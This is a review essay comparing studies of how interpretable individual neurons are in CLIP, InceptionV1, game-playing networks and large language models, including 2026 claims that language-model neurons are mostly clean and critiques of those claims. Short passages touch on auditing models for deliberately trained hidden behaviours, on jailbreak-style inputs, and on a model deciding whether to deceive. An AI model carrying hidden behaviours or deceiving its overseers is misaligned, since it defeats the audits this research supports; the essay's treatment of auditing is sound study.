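Wider layers, those with more units relative to the rest of their model, tended to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel took this as a hint that making models wider, though not adding layers, could make them more interpretable. They warned that depth might be confounding the comparison, because deeper layers also scored higher. In a typical network, scores fell over the first fifth, rose steadily after that and fell again in the last tenth, the part where CLIP's multimodal neurons are. The rise in CLIP's scores is therefore less distinctive than it seemed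 in 2023.

The team also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass, when it was still a poor classifier, and then declined as its accuracy improved. Even before training, its units scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour. The researchers suggested that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, the score can fall as a network moves towards the richer concepts that Olah expected. But he also expected people to recognise those concepts easily, and there is little sign of that here.

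### Features instead of neurons

Replacing neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder avoids the assumption that each neuron represents one concept. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel saw no strong benefit from this in a layer of InceptionV1 that was already easy to interpret, with a score of 0.91. In a layer of a ResNet-50 that was harder to interpret, the features raised the score from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

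Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, asked people to rate features and neurons from a vision transformer without telling them which were which. Sixteen non-experts and the researchers all found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. However, the "neurons" appear to be the numbers passed between layers, as in Joseph and colleagues' comparison.

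Colin and colleagues also used features, but replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active, and a feature visualization. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in a sentence. A click on the most active spot scored 100, and the chance level was 50. The researchers scored descriptions by how similar in meaning different people's sentences were.

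| Model | Training | Clicks | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | **86.0** | **0.519** |
| CLIP ViT-B | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

CLIP scored lower than the same-sized ViT-B trained on labels, which goes against the idea that captions make a model's features easier for people to understand. However, the researchers again used ImageNet photographs and chose the features that mattered most for sorting them into ImageNet's categories, so the features that captions add had little chance to appear. CLIP's features were also unstable. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start recovered only about half of them, compared with 80% for the ViT-B trained on labels.

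The two models trained on labels differ mainly in size, and the larger one did better on both tasks in the table. They scored almost the same (0.273 and 0.274) on a third measure, how well the descriptions fitted the images. The comparison is weak evidence that larger models are more interpretable, because it involves only one pair of models. Every model in the study except ViT-S was the same size, and Colin and colleagues left open whether the pattern would hold for larger ones.

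They found that people did best with models whose features are active in small, well-defined parts of an image. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found none. The newer result is based on averages for six models, which may differ in other ways that affect how well people do. Still, it offers a simple explanation for CLIP's lower score, which is that people have no obvious place to click when a feature is active across a whole scene.

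Colin and colleagues also suggested that these models may have developed "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. These resemble the alien concepts on the far side of Olah's graph. The experiment can't distinguish such a feature from a confused one, because people would fail to locate or describe either.

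## Studies that vary training data, architecture or size

The models in these experiments differed in design and training as well as size, so the cause of even a large gap between two of them would have been unclear. Other researchers have changed the training data, architecture or size of a network while keeping more of the other factors the same. Most of them worked on a video game, an image classifier or language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

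### More varied levels in a video game

*Understanding RL Vision*, which Olah thought was the most rigorous evidence for his hope, studies networks that play the video game CoinRun. The player has to get past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many a network sees during training. Hilton and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different numbers of levels, from 100 upwards, and judged what share of each network's features they could interpret.

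Training on just 100 levels made the features much harder to interpret. With more levels, the share of interpretable features and the network's success on new levels both tended to rise. The researchers proposed that interpretable features appear if and only if the training data is varied enough. A network trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, for instance by jumping whenever a particular arrangement of blocks appears. Across thousands of levels, the same buzzsaw appears among many different arrangements, so detecting the buzzsaw itself is more useful.

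The network's capacity stayed the same throughout, so this result favours Olah's overfitting explanation over the limited-capacity one. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because the features were combinations of neurons found by a mathematical method.

The hypothesis is about variety, and more images add variety only if they show something new. This may be why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from larger datasets. ImageNet's photographs may already be varied enough to produce clear detectors for fur or wheels. If so, CLIP's larger dataset might help only with subjects that ImageNet mostly lacks, a benefit their test could hardly detect.

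### InceptionV1 with a changed architecture

The last layer of InceptionV1 used to be a standard example of how confusing a network can be. Researchers once thought people could interpret only about 5% of its neurons, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about an essay by Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata blames the confusion mainly on the network's design. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

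This tests the effect of architecture much more cleanly than comparing InceptionV1 with CLIP, which differ in almost everything. It also weakens the case that captions or scale made CLIP's neurons clear. If a network trained only on ImageNet's labels can have a last layer in which nearly every neuron makes sense, then clear neurons there don't require captions, 400 million images or a larger model. Captions may still explain why CLIP's neurons are abstract, since a neuron can be clear without being abstract. For example, a neuron for one breed of dog can be clear even if it doesn't respond to the breed's written name.

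Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has several neurons for specific kinds.

Cammarata reports that the small networks had broader concepts, and a broad concept such as "car" is as easy to understand as a narrow one. The capacity explanation would instead lead us to expect a small network to use muddled substitutes for concepts, and the superposition hypothesis would lead us to expect it to put unrelated concepts in the same neurons. An even smaller network might still be confusing, but within the range he tried, size changed how specific the neurons' concepts were more than it changed how clear they were.

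One weakness of this evidence is that the scores have almost no room to improve. If people can interpret 99% of the neurons in a small network, a larger one can't score much higher, even if its neurons are clearer. A measure that leaves more room for higher scores, such as how accurately people predict a neuron's response to new images, could detect smaller differences.

The results also seem to conflict with the human experiment. Cammarata's team reports that over 99% of last-layer neurons are readable in newer designs such as ConvNeXt, yet people found ConvNeXt-B's neurons harder to predict than those of the original InceptionV1. The two studies measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from every layer and gave outsiders a few photographs, while Cammarata's team focused on the last layer and used tools they had improved for that work. It would help to run the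 human experiment on the last layers of the old and new versions of InceptionV1, since they differ only in architecture.

### What the cat-and-car neuron detects

Cammarata also now thinks that unit 4e:55, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common. The neuron was the evidence that first persuaded researchers that InceptionV1 packs unrelated concepts together, and an article he co-wrote made it a standard example.

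ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that feature visualization tends to add whiskers and fur, which makes a neuron look like an animal detector. Researchers therefore constrained the method to follow the activation path that real images produce. They also looked at what pushed the neuron's value lowest. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats raised the value, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

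The flames and the water are the most persuasive part of this evidence because they are neither cats nor cars. If the neuron responded to two unrelated subjects, that would not explain its response to a fireboat. But "V shape" is a very broad label, and broad labels easily fit everything that activates a neuron. Testing the label would require collecting many V-shaped things, such as open books and flying geese, and counting how many of them raise the neuron's activation.

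The other example was a circuit in which the signal from a car neuron seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues had called this superposition and assumed that later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that this was the only such circuit he ever saw. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, such as the front of a car or a dog looking at the photographer, and later neurons use this information to recognise both.

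If Cammarata is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in a real image network was a mistake. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in networks trained on photographs.

When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, the deep layers were still messy, and he doesn't claim that every neuron has a single subject. He followed the least legible neurons he could find and saw them spread into neighbouring subjects during training, which he calls recursive generalization. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and a dog in a field of flowers, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

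A chain like this is easy to invent afterwards, because almost any two things can be connected in a few steps. Watching the neuron during training makes the explanation more credible, since the steps have to appear in the right order. It would be more convincing if someone predicted from a half-trained neuron what it would respond to next.

### Early results from language models

Researchers have varied model size more often in language models than in image models. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and write a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in other passages. The explanation's score measured how well the guesses matched the neuron's actual activations.

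Scores tended to fall as models grew from 98 million to 6.7 billion parameters, partly because larger models have more layers and neurons in the later layers scored badly. The researchers warned that the decline might come from the limits of their method. A neuron with a consistent but subtle meaning gets a low score if GPT-4 can't put that meaning into words.

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, found something closer to CLIP's multimodal neurons. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. One feature was active when the model was given text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a photograph of the bridge. The autoencoder was trained on text alone, so it could not have learned to link the photographs with the words, and the model must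 already have represented them in a similar way.

For 82% of the features the team checked, however, no neuron's activations had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's. So Claude 3 Sonnet represented abstract concepts, but mostly without neurons dedicated to them. The title refers to scaling up the autoencoder, which the researchers trained in versions with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They used only one language model, so the study can't show whether a larger one has clearer concepts.

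### The 2026 claim that neurons are clean

Cammarata's 2026 estimates are far more optimistic. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, when Anthropic researchers studied a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

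The larger models' apparent clarity may not be due to their size, because the people, the tools and the scoring rules all changed between 2023 and 2026, and the newer models also differ in design and training. Comparing InceptionV1 with CLIP has the same problem. To learn anything about the effect of size, researchers would have to apply the 2026 tools to the one-layer model as well.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the essay's claims in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

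To test how many of the activations matter, they first kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Then they traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it. They sorted each neuron's activations into groups, called modes, by the role the neuron played. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered much more than the others. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, much as "Philadelphia" and "Philip" share a beginning, so this may be a language model's version of a conjoined neuron.

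Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- A model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put these guesses in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
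- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Someone with the description "Colorado" could pass it even if the neuron also responded to Utah. The writing test is harder to pass with a wrong description. This test resembles feature visualization, but the result has to be text that fits a description. In contrast, Bocini's strongest images for the Trump neuron showed nothing that people could recognise.

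Arora and colleagues had already used neurons to trace circuits in language models, which is another reason, besides Goodfire's findings, to take neurons seriously again.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, but they defined "clean" differently, by a neuron's output rather than the inputs that activate it. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap interpreted that list, which can have one meaning even if the inputs that activate the neuron have nothing in common. An automated description of their "John" neuron, based on what activated it, didn't mention "John".

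They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to another layer. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip shows how much the definition matters. Goh and colleagues counted such neurons as polysemantic, but the newer studies would ask different questions about them:

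| Question | Likely answer for the "Phil" neuron |
|---|---|
| Does it respond to unrelated things? | Yes |
| Does it have one main job, with related offshoots? | Yes, if the other meanings grew out of the letters "Phil" |
| How many different roles does it play in the network? | Up to three, or one if the others hardly matter |
| Does it contribute two unrelated concepts at once? | No, if it contributes only the letters "Phil" |

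The same neuron could therefore count for or against a claim that CLIP is clean. For the same reason, the 76% of neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable can't be compared with the 90% for Qwen3-32B or the 1% from Shone and Dunlap.

A definition based on output is useful if the aim is to control a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that using neurons to steer language models worked about as well as methods that require training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, even though the auditor didn't have a full explanation of those models.

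### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, so they couldn't determine how it changes with size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and calculated how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

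In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
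|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so larger models are sparser, but they have more neurons to examine.

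These counts can be used to estimate how many unclear neurons would remain if most were clear, though they don't measure how many are clear. If 90% of the needed neurons were clear in both the smallest and the largest Gemma 3, a researcher studying a single token would face about 1,400 unclear neurons in the small model and 28,600 in the large one. To get the large model's number down to 1,400, 99.5% of its needed neurons would have to be clear.

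The way inneratom-ai set the limit may slightly exaggerate the increase. Larger models predict text better, so their loss starts lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. For example, if a small model's loss is 3 and a large model's is 2, the limit allows the small model's loss to rise by 0.087 but the large model's by only 0.058. The large model has to stay closer to its original performance, which takes more neurons.

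Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) found that wider networks develop units that researchers can remove with little effect, as well as units whose activity closely matches that of others. Duplicate units save researchers work, as repeated circuits do, but not all of the extra width is redundant. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) describes pruning experiments, which delete a network's smallest weights to find the core that it needs. The experiments showed that this core does not stay the same size as a network gets wider.

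### What the critics dispute

Some of the criticism concerns how Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity. Their model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and they left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted, compared with the published 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss. Either way, most of the activations still seem dispensable.

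The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, the neurons there receive only a narrow range of text, which hides any response they would have to other subjects. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group had not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

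testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, praised the work but wanted to know which texts Goodfire had used. People want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried, so an explanation that works on ordinary text may be of limited use. The critic suggested testing the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safety training. An explanation should also tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

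An average loss can hide these cases. Suppose all tokens start with the same loss. If removing the weak activations left 99% of tokens unaffected and almost quadrupled the loss on the remaining 1%, the average would rise by only 2.9%. If that 1% included the rare situations in which a model behaves dangerously, an auditor who ignored the weak activations would have discarded the evidence of that behavior.

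Others object to the conclusions people have drawn from the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a big reason to change one's view of the field. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

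Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. A researcher could know what nine out of ten neurons mainly do and still not know how millions of them together produce a program or a decision about whether to deceive someone. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and agrees that it is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is also central to CLIP, which has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise.

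### How far the language-model results apply to CLIP

Language models and CLIP's image networks use different kinds of neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) distinguishes the neurons inside each layer of a transformer from the list of numbers that the layers pass along and add to. She expects something like superposition in the list but not in the neurons. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, for example, each layer has 3,072 neurons, but all 12 layers share a list of 768 numbers, so there is much more pressure to pack information into the list. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

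This could explain why the units in several studies of CLIP's transformers looked so unclear compared with autoencoder features. The researchers had examined the numbers in the shared list, where Linsefors would expect concepts to overlap. The convolutional neurons studied in 2021 fall between the shared list and ordinary neurons. In the last layer of RN50x4, each neuron's value is the sum of what the final block of layers computes and what earlier blocks pass on, much like the shared list. But the network then sets negative totals to zero, as it does for ordinary neurons. We can't tell from Linsefors' argument or Goodfire's measurements how interpretable such a hybrid should be.

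Gandelsman and colleagues studied the neurons inside CLIP's transformer layers, and their findings look much less tidy than the recent results from language models. For their yacht neuron, someone inspired by the V-shape explanation might notice that pinstriped suits and the folds of a bullmastiff's neck both show rows of lines, or that yachts and convertibles both belong to rich people. Either idea could be right, but it would have to predict the neuron's effect on new images, such as ploughed fields or mansions.

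Goodfire's sparsity test would be easy to run on CLIP. Researchers could keep only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in RN50x4's last layer for each image, about 200 of the 2,560, and measure how much worse the model gets at matching images with captions. Goh and colleagues' results suggest that the drop would depend on the subject of the image. Accuracy might fall only slightly for photographs of Trump, because one neuron responds to him so strongly. It might fall further for photographs of Mike Pence, whom CLIP recognises partly through a weaker response in the same neuron.

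Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are more relevant to CLIP's size than the language-model studies, because they used images and kept the training data the same. If CLIP behaves similarly, its larger versions should have narrower neurons rather than clearer ones. Region neurons could be used to test this, since CLIP models already differ in how finely they divide Europe and Africa. Mapping the area that each region neuron covers would show whether these neurons divide as CLIP grows, as the car neurons did in InceptionV1. Each model size would need several training runs to allow for chance.
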